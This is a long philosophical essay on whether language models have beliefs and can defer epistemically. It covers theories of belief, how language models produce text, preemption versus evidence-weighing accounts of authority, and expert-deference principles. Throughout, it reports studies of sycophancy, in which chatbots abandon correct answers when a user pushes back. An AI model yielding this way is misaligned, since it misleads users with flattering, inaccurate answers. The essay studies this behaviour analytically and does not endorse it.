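# Whether artificial systems have beliefs and other propositional attitudes, and whether they can defer to others' judgement

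## Propositional attitudes and the artificial systems in question

Propositional attitudes are states such as believing, wanting or doubting that something is so. Philosophers developed the notion for human minds, but by the 1970s they and computer scientists were also asking whether machines could have such states, and today's chatbots have revived the debate. The question matters for deference, which is, roughly, taking a view because someone else holds it, since a system that cannot hold views would seem unable to defer.

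Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether the capital of Australia is (A) Canberra or (B) Sydney. The chatbot correctly answers A. The user writes "I think it is B", and the chatbot apologises and switches to B. Most onlookers would say that it deferred to the user. For this to be literally true, the chatbot must have ended up with a view about the capital, and the user's opinion must have caused that view. A person who says "fine, B" just to end an argument gives the same answer without deferring on what the capital is.

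Researchers study such exchanges as sycophancy, a model's excessive agreement with what the user appears to think or want. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) describes a multiple-choice version similar to the one above. The experimenters kept only questions that a model answered correctly both before and after they swapped the options, to exclude answers that were correct only because the model favoured a particular letter. They then counted how many of these questions the model got wrong after a user stated a wrong opinion.

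Models differ a great deal in how far they yield to a user's opinion. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, gave eleven leading models 240 short moral stories and asked whether the narrator had acted wrongly. They compared each conversation with a copy without the user's line. When the user stated the opposite verdict fairly confidently, the rate of changed answers rose by 38 percentage points in OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, by about 3 in Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, and not at all in Anthropic's Opus 5. The effect was about 40 points larger on stories where a model's repeated answers had split than on stories where all 21 repetitions agreed. We would expect this pattern from a thinker who gives more weight to other people's opinions when unsure, but also from any mechanism near a tipping point, so the pattern alone does not establish whether any model deferred.

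A chatbot is sometimes right to change its answer. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes giving up a correct answer under pushback that adds no new information from correcting a wrong answer when relevant evidence arrives. A user's remark "I think it is B" does not fit clearly into either category. It contains no argument, but a well-informed person's sincere opinion is some evidence, and the chatbot usually cannot tell how well informed the user is.

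### Propositions and the stances one can take towards them

A proposition is something that can be true or false and that a that-clause expresses, such as that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Different sentences can express the same proposition, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss". A propositional attitude is a state of taking a stance towards a proposition. People can take different stances towards the same proposition, as when one person hopes that it is true and another fears that it is.

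A gardener thinking about the afternoon's weather can have most of the attitudes that matter here. If she takes it to be true that it will rain, she believes that it will. If she wants it to rain, she desires that it rain. If she has decided to move her seedlings indoors, she intends to do so. If she assumes only for the sake of argument that it will rain, perhaps to work out whether the gutter would overflow, she supposes that it will.

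A person's credence that it will rain is her degree of belief that it will, a number from 0 (certain that it will not) to 1 (certain that it will). Philosophers often tie credence to betting, so that someone with a credence of 0.75 would pay up to 75 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it rains and nothing otherwise. Belief may not simply be high credence, since someone with a ticket in a large fair lottery can have a credence of 0.9999 that it will lose and still regard the matter as open.

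To accept a proposition is to adopt it as a premise for reasoning or action, whether or not one believes it. The gardener may accept that it will rain, and plan the day accordingly, while thinking it equally likely to stay dry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives cases of acceptance without belief and of belief without acceptance. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that a scientist may accept a theory as a basis for research without thinking it literally true. In an example from Michael Bratman, a person about to climb a ladder may believe that it is stable but, because a fall would be serious, decline to accept this until after checking.

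Attitudes also differ in what philosophers call direction of fit. A belief is meant to fit the world, whereas a desire is satisfied when the world comes to fit it. If it stays dry, the gardener is mistaken if she believed that it would rain, but if she only wanted rain, she is disappointed and has not erred in the same way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* compares beliefs to assertions and desires to commands.

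Both parts of an attitude, the proposition and the stance, matter when the subject is a machine. The philosopher Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that finding the concepts "kill" and "humans" active inside a system would not show whether it represented an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even if the proposition were known, it would matter whether the system had it as a goal, as part of its model of the world, or as a supposition. Similarly, in the exchange about Australia, some state inside the chatbot might represent Sydney as the capital, and that state might be a belief or a premise accepted for the rest of the conversation. Or the chatbot might represent only the true proposition that the *user* thinks Sydney is the capital, which a well-informed person could believe without changing their own view of which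 city is the capital.

What it takes for a state to be a belief is itself in dispute. The main families of theory are these:

- Representationalists hold that a belief is an inner state that represents a proposition and plays a certain causal role, for example in inference and in choosing actions.
- Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act, and on some versions to think and feel, as though it were true.
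- Interpretationists hold that a system has the beliefs and desires that best make sense of its behaviour.
- Functionalists hold that a state is a belief because of its typical causes and effects, a view that one can combine with any of the three above.
- Normativists hold that a belief is in part a state that is defective if it is false or unjustified.
- Eliminativists hold that there are no beliefs, in people or in anything else, and that a mature science of the mind will drop the word.

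### How a language model produces text

Most current chatbots run on a large language model. The description here follows Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. A language model is an artificial neural network, a very large arrangement of simple arithmetic units. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the weights by adjusting them little by little until the network does its task well.

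The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token of the input into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer an operation called attention updates the numbers for a token by mixing in information from other tokens. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", this is how the numbers for "it" come to reflect the fact that "it" means the class. The values that the network computes on the way are its activations. At the end of the stack comes a probability for every token in the vocabulary:

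P(next token | all the tokens so far)

A program uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating these steps until the answer is complete. It often picks partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. The model's context is the text it is currently processing, including its own earlier answers.

In the opening exchange, the network first computes probabilities for a context that ends with the question. With made-up figures, the token "A" might get 0.9 and "B" 0.08. Later the context also contains the first answer and the user's "I think it is B", and the same network with the same weights might give "A" 0.3 and "B" 0.65. Because these are probabilities of tokens, 0.65 for the letter "B" is not necessarily a credence of 0.65 that Sydney is the capital. The letter may be likely for reasons unrelated to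 geography.

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, developers train the network to predict the next token in text and computer code, often trillions of words of it. The resulting base model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Given the first half of an argument between two people, for example, it may well write the rest of both sides. In post-training, developers turn the base model into a chatbot. They train it on sample conversations, and then on people's rankings of its answers, to make it more likely to produce answers that people judge helpful, honest and harmless. For many recent models, they add a stage that trains the model to write out its reasoning before it answers, commonly by rewarding final answers that a program can check are correct.

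If the people who rate a model's answers like being agreed with, training on their ratings will make the model more likely to agree. Tran (2026) reports in *Not One Belief* that earlier research has traced sycophancy partly to this. A switch from A to B may therefore have several sources in the same weights: what pretraining text suggests about how such conversations go, what raters preferred, and whatever the model has learned about when to trust other people's judgement.

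In current computing usage, an agent is a language model connected to tools such as a search engine, a database or a program that runs code. The model's output can call a tool, and the result is added to the model's context. If a user said "I think it is B", an agent could look up the capital before replying. It would then have two sources to weigh, instead of the one available to the plain chatbot.

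Millière and Buckner call it the redescription fallacy to conclude that a system cannot believe anything because it only predicts tokens. Next-token prediction is the objective used to train the base model, and it doesn't fully describe what the trained system does. Post-training also has aims other than prediction. This removes a quick argument against attitudes in language models but doesn't supply one in favour.

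### Where attitudes would be, if there were any

At any moment, people are not thinking about most of what they believe. Someone who is asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France. A stored belief like this, ready for use, is dispositional. A belief that is active at the moment, as when someone works out that France has won more medals than Australia, is occurrent, and Chalmers suggests "judgment" as a better name. He proposes that in a neural network, the activations would encode occurrent attitudes and the weights would encode dispositional ones.

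The conversation changes only the context and the activations, not the weights. So if the chatbot had a dispositional belief that Canberra is the capital, and that belief is in the weights, it still has the belief after saying "B".

Tran took 81 trivia questions that Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, got wrong even when asked again. Starting a new conversation corrected none of the errors, as one would expect if they lay in the model's weights. Stating the correct answer in the conversation corrected between 75 and 95 per cent of them, depending on the wording, but only for that conversation.

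Still, the division into weights and activations is probably too simple. Midway through a conversation, a chatbot that has switched to B may also be disposed to keep saying B, build on it and use it when asked for travel advice. This disposition is short-lived and depends on the context as much as on the weights. Whether it counts as a belief depends on how long a belief has to last, and some human beliefs, such as where one has parked the car, are also short-lived.

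### A thermostat and a chess program

Philosophers argued about machine belief long before chatbots existed, and two devices were their main examples. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist McCarthy (1979) ascribed exactly three possible beliefs to a simple thermostat (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He argued that the ascription meets reasonable standards because the states arise from observation, do not contradict one another and lead to action that serves the goal. He also granted that it is unnecessary, because anyone can understand a thermostat without it, and that he was partly trying to provoke.

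In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) saw a difficulty in saying what a thermostat's states are about. The same mechanism can regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it is connected to other equipment. Nothing inside it concerns heat in particular, so "the room is too cold" is more specific than any content the device can have.

Attributing beliefs and goals to a strong chess program helps an opponent predict its moves. The opponent could in principle predict them from physics or from the program's code, but Dennett (1971) observed in *Intentional Systems* that the best programs had already become too complex for even their designers to predict that way. It is more practical to assume that the program has information about the board and aims at checkmate, and to ask what the best move would be. By contrast, Dennett dismissed the description of a lectern as a rational agent that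 wants to stay where it is, because it predicts nothing that one did not already know.

A chess program can show a belief-like pattern without storing a sentence that expresses it. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the older literature, a program nearly always brings its queen out early, though its code contains no instruction to do so. The habit emerges from many smaller rules. Philosophers who define belief by behaviour can attribute to the program something like the belief that it should get its queen out early, while those who require an inner representation will have trouble finding one. Most philosophers would not call it a literal belief in either case.

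Chalmers proposes a way to describe such devices without deciding whether they have minds. He says a thermostat that registers 60 degrees and is set to 70 has two "generalized" propositional attitudes, one that can be right or wrong about the temperature and one that the temperature can satisfy or fail to satisfy. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the classic literature counted thermostats and chess computers as believers only on strongly dispositionalist views, or in a borrowed sense. The encyclopedia says language models may qualify on a wider range of theories because their capacity to represent things may be much richer.

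A plainer difference, relevant to deference, is whether a system can take in someone else's judgement. Turning a thermostat's dial changes its target, but nobody can tell the thermostat that its reading is wrong. A chess program takes an opponent's moves as input, but not the opponent's opinion of the position. When Dennett imagined enriching the thermostat until its states really were about heat, one of the parts he added was an ear, so that someone could tell it how cold the room was. Chatbots receive claims of that sort all the time, including ones like "I think it is B".

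## What epistemic deference consists of

The word "defer" has at least three meanings, and a chatbot that changes its answer from A to B might be deferring in any of these senses. To defer epistemically is to settle or change one's view on a question because of what another party thinks or says about it. For example, a walker who thinks a mushroom is edible defers epistemically if she changes her mind because an experienced forager says it is poisonous.

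Semantic deference is relying on other speakers for what a word refers to. Someone who cannot tell a spruce from a larch can still say "there's a spruce by the gate" and mean what botanists mean by "spruce", so he is mistaken if the tree is a larch. He can do this without taking anyone's opinion about the tree.

Practical deference means letting another party decide what happens, whatever one believes. In an extreme example, Anthropic's published guidance for its Claude models prohibits Claude from undermining appropriate human oversight, even to stop someone else from carrying out a much more dangerous bioweapons attack. Anthropic accepts this drawback for the sake of predictability. A system could follow such a rule while believing that its overseers were wrong.

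Epistemic and practical authority often go together. Jäger's *Epistemic Authority* (2022) describes a fire chief who has the power to give orders because she knows more than others about fires. But a firefighter can obey an order he thinks is wrong, whereas he cannot take the chief's word for something without trusting her to be right about it. A chatbot that writes "B" might likewise be letting the user decide only what it writes.

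### Five conditions

Only epistemic deference seems to require that the system have a view of the question. A system defers to a source in this sense if it meets five conditions:

1. The system has some stance on the question, such as a belief or a credence.
2. It registers what the source holds or says about the question.
3. It treats the source as more or less reliable on questions of that kind.
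4. Its stance changes because of what the source holds or says, and not by coincidence.
5. The change shows in what the system goes on to infer and do.

Someone who defers must have a stance by the end of the conversation, but need not have had one before it. A child who has never heard of Canberra, for example, can defer to a teacher about it. The need for a stance is the starting point of the presupposition argument, that a system can defer epistemically only if it has propositional attitudes.

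This requirement does not apply to the source. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, describes a creationist teacher whose faith keeps her from believing that Homo sapiens evolved from Homo erectus, but who reliably teaches her pupils that it did. The pupils can defer to what she says even though she does not believe it. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that some AI systems may already be epistemic authorities because they are reliable, and takes this as a reason to reject accounts that require an authority to have beliefs. That argument concerns people who defer to machines, but when a machine defers, its own beliefs are at issue.

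A chatbot can be affected by a source's words without registering what the source says. The letter B in a user's message might make "B" a more likely answer simply because letters that have just occurred tend to recur. To meet the second condition, the chatbot must register that the user thinks the answer is B. We would then expect it to respond differently to "I think it is B" and "I used to think it was B".

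*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2006) separates two sides of reliability with the example of a weather forecaster. One can defer to her information, because she has all of one's own data and more, and to her judgement, meaning the way she forms opinions from the data. If she is plainly drunk, she may still have excellent information, but her judgement is poor. One can also defer to an equal. Elga thinks that a friend who is one's equal on a question deserves as much weight as oneself, and even a modest shift towards the friend's opinion is partial deference. The third condition rules out a system that would shift its opinion as far for a coin toss as for a geographer.

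The fourth condition is that the system would have moved the other way if the source had said the opposite. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski builds a similar idea into her theory of authority. *Epistemic Authority*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of her 2012 book of that name, explains that one's reason for adopting an authority's belief does not depend on what the belief is. Had the authority believed q instead of p, one would have had reason to believe q. This also separates deference from persuasion. If a system follows a user's proof step by step, the proof itself persuades it, and the same proof from a stranger would have persuaded it too.

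A chatbot that has really come to believe that Sydney is Australia's capital should, other things equal, act on that belief, for example by sending a diplomat there to visit embassies. If it answers "Sydney" but then books the diplomat a flight to Canberra, it has given an answer without changing its belief.

### Replacing one's own reasons, or weighing them

The five conditions don't settle how much a source's view should count against reasons the system already has. Joseph Raz developed one answer, preemption, for political authority, and Zagzebski applied it to belief. In her version, the fact that an authority believes p is a reason to believe p that replaces one's other reasons concerning p. She compares this to stopping at a red light. A driver who accepts the authority of the law stops because the law requires it. She knows that she is in a hurry and that a ticket would cost her money,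 but neither plays a part in her decision.

On the total evidence view, an authority's word is a piece of evidence, perhaps a very strong one, to be weighed with the rest. Lackey, who defends this view, compares experts to expert witnesses at a trial. Jurors often hear experts from both sides and must reach a verdict on all the evidence. They would have little to do if an expert's word replaced all their other reasons.

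Suppose that a system has a credence of 0.3 in p, and a source then says that p is true. The source is right 80 per cent of the time whichever way the truth lies, so it says p in 80 per cent of the cases where p is true and in 20 per cent of the cases where p is false. Weighing the source's word with the system's earlier view gives

P(p | source says p) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

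If the system instead lets the source's reliability stand in for its own view, its new credence is 0.8.

In an imagined set of 1,000 questions like this one, p is true in 300 cases, and the source says so in 240 of them. In the other 700 cases p is false, but the source says that it is true in 140 of them. The source therefore says that p is true 380 times, and it is right in 240 of those cases, or 63 per cent.

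Raz's argument for preemption, which Lackey calls the track record argument, concerns how often one ends up right. Suppose someone knows that an authority makes fewer mistakes than she does, but gives its verdict only some extra weight. Her error rate falls to the authority's in cases where the extra weight leads her to adopt its verdict, but stays as high as before where she still sides with herself, so she would do best always to adopt the authority's verdict. In the 1,000 questions, the source is right 800 times, while the system on its own would always answer "not p" and be right 700 times. If the system answered "not p" in a random half of the 380 cases where the source says p, and otherwise followed the source, it would be right about 750 times.

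Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a light flashes green 75 per cent of the time and red otherwise. Rats come to predict green every time and are right 75 per cent of the time. People tend to predict green on about three-quarters of the trials, which makes them right 62.5 per cent of the time.

Lackey replies that one can follow an authority every time without discarding one's own reasons, provided that the authority's word always outweighs them. This happens in the numerical example. With a credence of 0.63, the system considers p more likely than not, so it answers "p" whenever the source does, and it too is right 800 times. The two accounts differ there only over the credence, and weighing gives the more accurate one, because 63 per cent of the source's "p" verdicts are true, not 80 per cent. Someone with a credence of 0.8 after such a verdict would be willing to pay 75 cents for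 a bet that returns a dollar if p is true, and would lose about 12 cents per bet on average.

A credence of 0.8 would be correct if the system had started at 0.5, with no reason to lean either way. Moving from 0.3 to 0.8 therefore discards whatever led the system to 0.3. That is sensible if 0.3 was a poor guess, but not if it rested on good evidence the source had never considered.

Preemption also seems to leave people defenceless when an authority says something absurd. Zagzebski considers a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life, and replies that the patient can stop regarding the doctor as an authority. Lackey doubts that Zagzebski is entitled to this reply, because the patient can recognise the prescription as absurd only by using what she already knows, and preemption bars her from using it. If she may compare the doctor's advice with what she knows and withdraw her trust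 when they conflict, she is still weighing evidence.

Grundmann gives the more careful defence in *Preemptive Authority*, and agrees with Lackey that Zagzebski's reply fails. Grundmann compares an expert's word to the news that a red lamp is shining on some objects that look red. The news makes the red appearance useless as evidence about colour, rather than outweighing it, and looking again doesn't help. An expert's word does the same to one's own reasons, but only to those that belong to the expert's domain and that the expert has presumably considered already. So a patient in pain can reject a doctor's statement that she feels none, because she has access to the pain that the doctor lacks.

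Grundmann accepts that this will not block every absurd-sounding claim, and does not think it should, since some of them are true. For example, if someone added 12 metres to a rope that fitted tightly around the equator, the rope could stand about 1.9 metres off the ground all the way round, which most people find very hard to believe. But this defence also means that preemption applies to fewer cases. A chatbot that reads "I think it is B" from an anonymous user has little reason to suppose that the user is an expert, or has considered everything the chatbot learned about Australia in training.

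Critics of the total evidence view accuse it of double counting. Grundmann imagines a pupil, Sara, who hears that according to Einstein there is no absolute fact about whether two events are simultaneous. Her everyday experience suggests otherwise. But Einstein had such experience too and took it into account, so if Sara weighs hers as well, she counts it twice. Her conclusion will then differ from Einstein's, which by her own standards is the better response to the evidence.

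Suppose, in the numerical example, that the source knows all the evidence behind the system's credence of 0.3, has already weighed it, and reports a credence of 0.63. If the system mistakenly treats this report as fresh evidence and combines it with its own 0.3, it multiplies odds of about 0.43 by odds of about 1.7 and arrives at a credence of roughly 0.42 instead of the correct 0.63.

A defender of total evidence can answer that this is bad weighing. Good weighing accounts for overlap between reasons, so if the source has already considered all the system's reasons, they should make no further difference. Jäger also questions whether agreement between an authority and a layperson adds nothing. If I learn that an authority holds my view partly for my reason, I learn something about how good that reason was.

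I find the answer convincing as far as it goes, but it leaves little difference between the two accounts. Careful weighing and preemption lead to the same credence when a source has responded well to all of one's reasons, and to different credences only when the source has missed something.

Lange's version of the total evidence view is close to this meeting point. Lange holds that a user should defer to an AI system unless the question lies outside its validated domain, it shows signs of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. Lange wrote this list for people who rely on AI, but a language model could use the same tests to decide whether to defer to a person.

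An experimenter can tell weighing from replacement by keeping the source fixed and varying the system's own evidence. If the system's final view also varies, it is weighing. Huang and Zhang found that models yield more on stories where they give different answers when asked repeatedly. If this yielding is deference at all, it fits weighing better than replacement.

### Treating a source as an expert

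Philosophers who work with credences have a compact way to describe complete deference. Elga, adapting terminology that Haim Gaifman introduced in 1988, says that one treats a source as an expert about p if, for every number x,

P(p | the expert's credence in p is x) = x

Here P represents the deferring agent's credences. If Elga's forecaster has a credence of 0.6 in rain, so does Elga, and the same holds for any other credence and any other proposition about the weather.

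The principle also limits what one can expect the expert to think. A system with a credence of 0.3 in p must expect the expert's credence to average 0.3. If the expert's credence can only be 0.8 or 0.2, the system must give 0.8 a probability of one in six, since 1/6 × 0.8 + 5/6 × 0.2 = 0.3. But the system in the earlier example expects its source to say p 38 per cent of the time, so it cannot consistently treat the source as an expert whose credence is 0.8 whenever it says p. The source is right 80 per cent of the time whether p is true or false, which is different from being right in 80 per cent of the cases where it says p.

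Sometimes the source has good judgement but lacks a piece of information. Elga imagines that he has been secretly seeding the clouds, and that the forecaster, who does not know this, gives rain only 5 per cent. He should not copy her figure. He should adopt the credence that she would have if she knew about the seeding, which Elga calls treating her as a guru:

P(p | the advisor has credences P′) = P′(p | X)

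where X is the extra information. Elga thinks that complete deference of either kind is rarely reasonable. If the forecaster became confident that it would rain eggplants, he would conclude that she had gone mad. And even a perfect advisor would not deserve absolute trust from people who might be wrong about which advisors are good.

### Experts who are unsure of themselves

The expert principle fails when an expert doubts that its own opinion is the one to trust. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, call such experts modest. The following example adds a story to their simplest model. Two radiologists, Ann and Ben, look at a scan. Ann's credence that there is a tumour is 0.7 and Ben's is 0.4, and everyone involved knows both figures. Let "the expert" be whichever of them has the credence closer to the truth, which is Ann if there is a tumour and Ben if there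 is not.

Suppose a patient learns that the expert's credence is 0.7. The expert must then be Ann, so there is a tumour, and the patient should be certain of it. But under the expert principle, the patient's credence should be only 0.7. Ann's own credence is 0.7 because she does not know that she is the expert. The same problem arises with any modest expert, because someone who supposes that particular credences are the expert's is sure that they are, while the expert who holds those credences is not.

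A popular repair, which resembles Elga's guru, is to adopt the credence that the expert would have after learning that it was the expert. Ann would then be certain of a tumour, as the patient is, and the conflict disappears. Dorst and colleagues object that the repaired principle is too weak. Suppose that "the expert" meant whichever radiologist is *further* from the truth. The patient and the radiologist would still agree once both knew who the "expert" was, so the patient would satisfy the principle. Yet nobody should defer to this "expert", because it leans towards the wrong answer every time.

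Their own proposal is that "deferring opinions is deferring decisions". To defer to an expert is to prefer, for every decision, that it be made using the expert's credences rather than one's own. A patient whose initial credence in a tumour is 0.5 would let the better radiologist decide, because that radiologist's credence is closer to the truth than the patient's whether or not there is a tumour. The patient would not let the worse radiologist decide, because that radiologist would always pick the losing side of an even-money bet on the tumour.

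This may sound like practical deference, but the preference comes from expecting the expert to be better informed. Dorst and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than one's own, on any reasonable measure of accuracy. They also prove it equivalent to a principle that they call Total Trust. For any quantity X and any threshold t,

E(X | the expert's estimate of X is at least t) ≥ t

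where E is one's own estimate. For a single proposition, this means that if one learns only that the expert's credence is at least 0.7, one's own should be at least 0.7 too. The patient's certainty about the tumour is compatible with that, though not with matching the expert exactly.

The principle has to cover quantities such as the payoff of a bet, because a version restricted to propositions allows some cases it should exclude. Dorst and colleagues construct such a case with three possibilities, to which the deferring party gives probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27. The expert would accept a bet that pays 29 in the first, loses 3 in the second and loses 13 in the third. The deferring party satisfies the restricted principle but expects to lose 0.26 on the bet, so it would not want the expert to decide.

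Most deference is also limited to certain questions. One defers to a forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last week's bananas. When deference is limited in this way, one can trust an expert with decisions without adopting her credences, even if she has no self-doubt. *Local Trust*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes Alice, who is somewhat overconfident when she is 75 per cent sure. One would not adopt her credence of 0.75, but one might still do better by letting her decide. One chooses whether to delegate before knowing what her credence will be, and the value of her other opinions can make up for slight overconfidence at 0.75.

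The source in the 0.3 example does not meet this standard. Suppose that its credence in p is 0.8 when it says p and 0.2 when it does not. The system would let the source choose sides in an even-money bet, because the source is right 80 per cent of the time and the system alone would be right only 70 per cent of the time. But the source would also buy a bet that costs 70 cents and pays a dollar if p is true whenever it said p. Given the system's credence of 0.63 in those cases, the expected loss is about 7 cents per bet, so the system would do better to make that decision itself. Its move from 0.3 to 0.63 is therefore partial deference, which can satisfy all five conditions without the system adopting the source's credence.

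## Whether a system must have beliefs in order to defer

When a source's word moves a system's credence from 0.3 to 0.63, the system must have had a credence to begin with. Someone who thinks that machines have no credences or beliefs will conclude that a chatbot that switches from A to B does not defer on what the capital is, whatever else it does. Someone who finds it obvious that the chatbot deferred may conclude that it has beliefs after all. Both rely on the presupposition argument:

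1. To defer to someone on whether p is true is to form or change one's attitude to p because of what that party thinks or says about it.
2. Only something with attitudes can form or change an attitude to p.
3. So a system that defers on whether p is true has attitudes.
4. So anyone who says that a system defers is committed to its having attitudes.

Attitudes include more than beliefs. A collector who is convinced that her painting is a Vermeer may defer to a curator who says that nobody can tell, and then believe neither that it is a Vermeer nor that it is not. So the argument, if sound, shows that a deferring system has some attitude to the proposition, but not that it believes the proposition or its opposite.

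The second premise is very hard to deny. But the argument works only if "attitude" means the same thing throughout. If a thermostat that registers 60 degrees has an attitude, as it does in Chalmers's generalized sense, the conclusion is easy to accept, but we learn little about minds from it. If only states much like human beliefs count, the conclusion is more interesting, but anyone who thinks a simpler state could serve the same function can challenge the first premise.

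The last step holds only for people who mean "defers" literally. A programmer may say that a spelling checker defers to the user's own list of words without implying that it has opinions about spelling. Researchers can also define the term for their own purposes. *Pander Score* (2026) counts a model as epistemically deferring when the degree of support it communicates for a proposition tracks the user's implied stance. The score is a slope that measures how far the model's expressed credence moves as the user's stance changes. It is near zero if the expressed credence stays about the same, and negative if it moves away from the user's stance. The slope is in log-odds, so a move from 0.95 to 0.99 counts about eight times as much as a move from 0.50 to 0.55.

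A courtier who privately disagrees with everything the king says, but never shows it, would score high on a measure of sycophancy. This isn't a flaw in the measure, but it means that researchers can report a system's high score without being committed to the view that the system has attitudes.

The argument therefore connects the question of whether a system defers with the question of whether it has attitudes, but it does not settle either. Before inferring from a system's deference that it has attitudes, one must show that it deferred in the full sense, and a changed answer is not enough to show that.

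### When people defer to a machine

Philosophers have debated a similar argument about people who defer to AI systems. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, reconstructs it from an article by Rico Hauswald as follows. An epistemic authority on a subject knows or understands much more about it than a novice does. Knowing and understanding require propositional attitudes such as belief. Language models have no such attitudes, so they cannot be epistemic authorities.

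Hauswald sees three possible responses: accept the conclusion, grant that language models have attitudes, or change the definition of an authority. He chooses the third. On his account, a user defers to a model by taking its outputs as signs of the truth that are strong enough for the user to adopt the attitude they suggest. The outputs are suitable for this if they are reliably related to the truth.

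In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) objects that this definition would make a tree's rings an epistemic authority, since they reliably indicate the tree's age. Hauswald could accept that result, but he would then have trouble explaining how consulting an authority differs from reading any other evidence.

Hauswald's definition still requires the user to adopt an attitude. So if a language model is the one deferring, the definition requires as much of it as the presupposition argument does.

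The premise that a source must know is doubtful in any case, as Lackey's example of the creationist teacher showed. Bell describes a professor who recognises that a language model wrote a student's essay on the collapse of the Soviet Union, but still learns something about Soviet media from it. Such cases challenge counter-closure principles, which hold roughly that knowledge cannot come from something that falls short of knowledge. Baggio's *Counter-closure principles in the age of complex software systems* examines whether these principles imply that AI systems that lack knowledge cannot produce it in their users.

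Some arguments for deferring to a machine refer to its beliefs when they need only refer to its reliability. The EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference* describes a proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that humanity should defer to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, whenever feasible. The stated reason is that its beliefs are more likely to be true than ours. This reason would be just as good with "answers" in place of "beliefs".

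Others set a high bar for expertise and distinguish it from authority. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, deny that AI systems can have genuine expertise. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply to another critic that comparing AI with experts was meant to show only that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They add that something can perhaps be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

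Mizrahi has two further objections, neither of which depends on belief. The first is that language models are "bullshit machines", in the philosophers' sense of producing statements without regard for whether they are true, so their outputs do not deserve the respect due to an authority. Hauswald's response in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective is titled *Why Shouldn't There be Reliable "Bullshit Machines"?* The question is fair, since tree rings are good evidence even though they have no regard for truth. Mizrahi's second objection is that a language model cannot take responsibility for its outputs.

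In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) develop the point about responsibility using the philosopher Robert Brandom's work. For Brandom, asserting something means committing oneself to defending it with reasons, so others can hold the speaker responsible for the assertion. If nobody can hold a machine responsible for anything, it cannot assert or testify. Sparrow and Flenady infer that a machine's output gives people a reason to believe something only if a person accepts responsibility for that output.

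The argument is about machines as sources, but it would also apply to machines that defer. Brandom treats both judgements and assertions as commitments for which one is responsible. If so, a machine that cannot be responsible could never judge that Sydney is the capital, on a user's word or otherwise. Brandom gives the example of a two-year-old who confidently announces that the house is on fire, but has no thought of grabbing a favourite toy and running. The child does not grasp what the words commit a speaker to do.

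Brandom holds that nonhuman animals only respond to stimuli and do not judge, so anyone who thinks that a dog can believe its owner is at the door has a reason to reject this view. Someone can also accept the lesson about the two-year-old without the part about responsibility. The child fails the fifth condition of deference, which is that a change of view shows in what one goes on to infer and do. A machine might meet that condition whether or not anyone could blame it.

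### Accepting without believing

One way to weaken the first premise is to replace belief with acceptance. In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen took belief to be a disposition to feel that something is true, and acceptance to be a policy of using it as a premise. A lawyer may accept her client's claim that he was at home at nine o'clock while privately thinking that he is lying. She builds the defence on the claim, infers that a witness who reports seeing him in a bar at that time must be mistaken, and looks for reasons why.

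The lawyer meets several conditions of deference. She registers what the client says, adopts a stance because he says it, and draws inferences from it. If he had said that he was at the cinema, she would have built a different case. A chatbot that answers "B" and then plans a diplomatic visit to Sydney might be doing something similar. We could establish this without settling whether it feels that Sydney is the capital, or whether it has feelings at all.

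But the lawyer doesn't defer to her client on where he was. She lets him decide what she will argue, while her own view of where he was stays the same. This is the most serious difficulty for the account, which seems to turn epistemic deference into a form of practical deference. She also fails the third condition, since she uses her client's word because of her job, not his reliability.

A defender could add that the system must accept the claim *because* it treats the source as reliable, and must use the claim to work out what is true as well as to decide what to do. A historian who takes a colleague's dating of a manuscript as a premise might meet this standard without feeling sure of the date. But each such requirement makes acceptance more like belief.

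Michael Bratman held that what a person accepts can reasonably differ between contexts at the same time, but what she believes should not. This suggests a way to tell acceptance from belief. A lawyer who accepts in court that her client was at home can refuse to bet on it over dinner with a friend, without contradicting anything she said in court. A chatbot that used "Sydney is the capital of Australia" for a user's quiz but planned a real trip around Canberra being the capital, in the same conversation, would look more like the lawyer than like someone who had changed her mind.

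Acceptance also does not avoid the presupposition argument. It is a propositional attitude, so a system that defers by accepting something still has attitudes. But acceptance may be easier to establish in a machine than belief, because it depends on how the system uses a proposition and not on how things seem to it.

### Instruments that take correction

A functional account defines deference without mentioning attitudes. On this account, a system defers to a source on whether p is true if it has a state that tracks whether p is true and a signal from that source adjusts the state by an amount that depends on the source's reliability.

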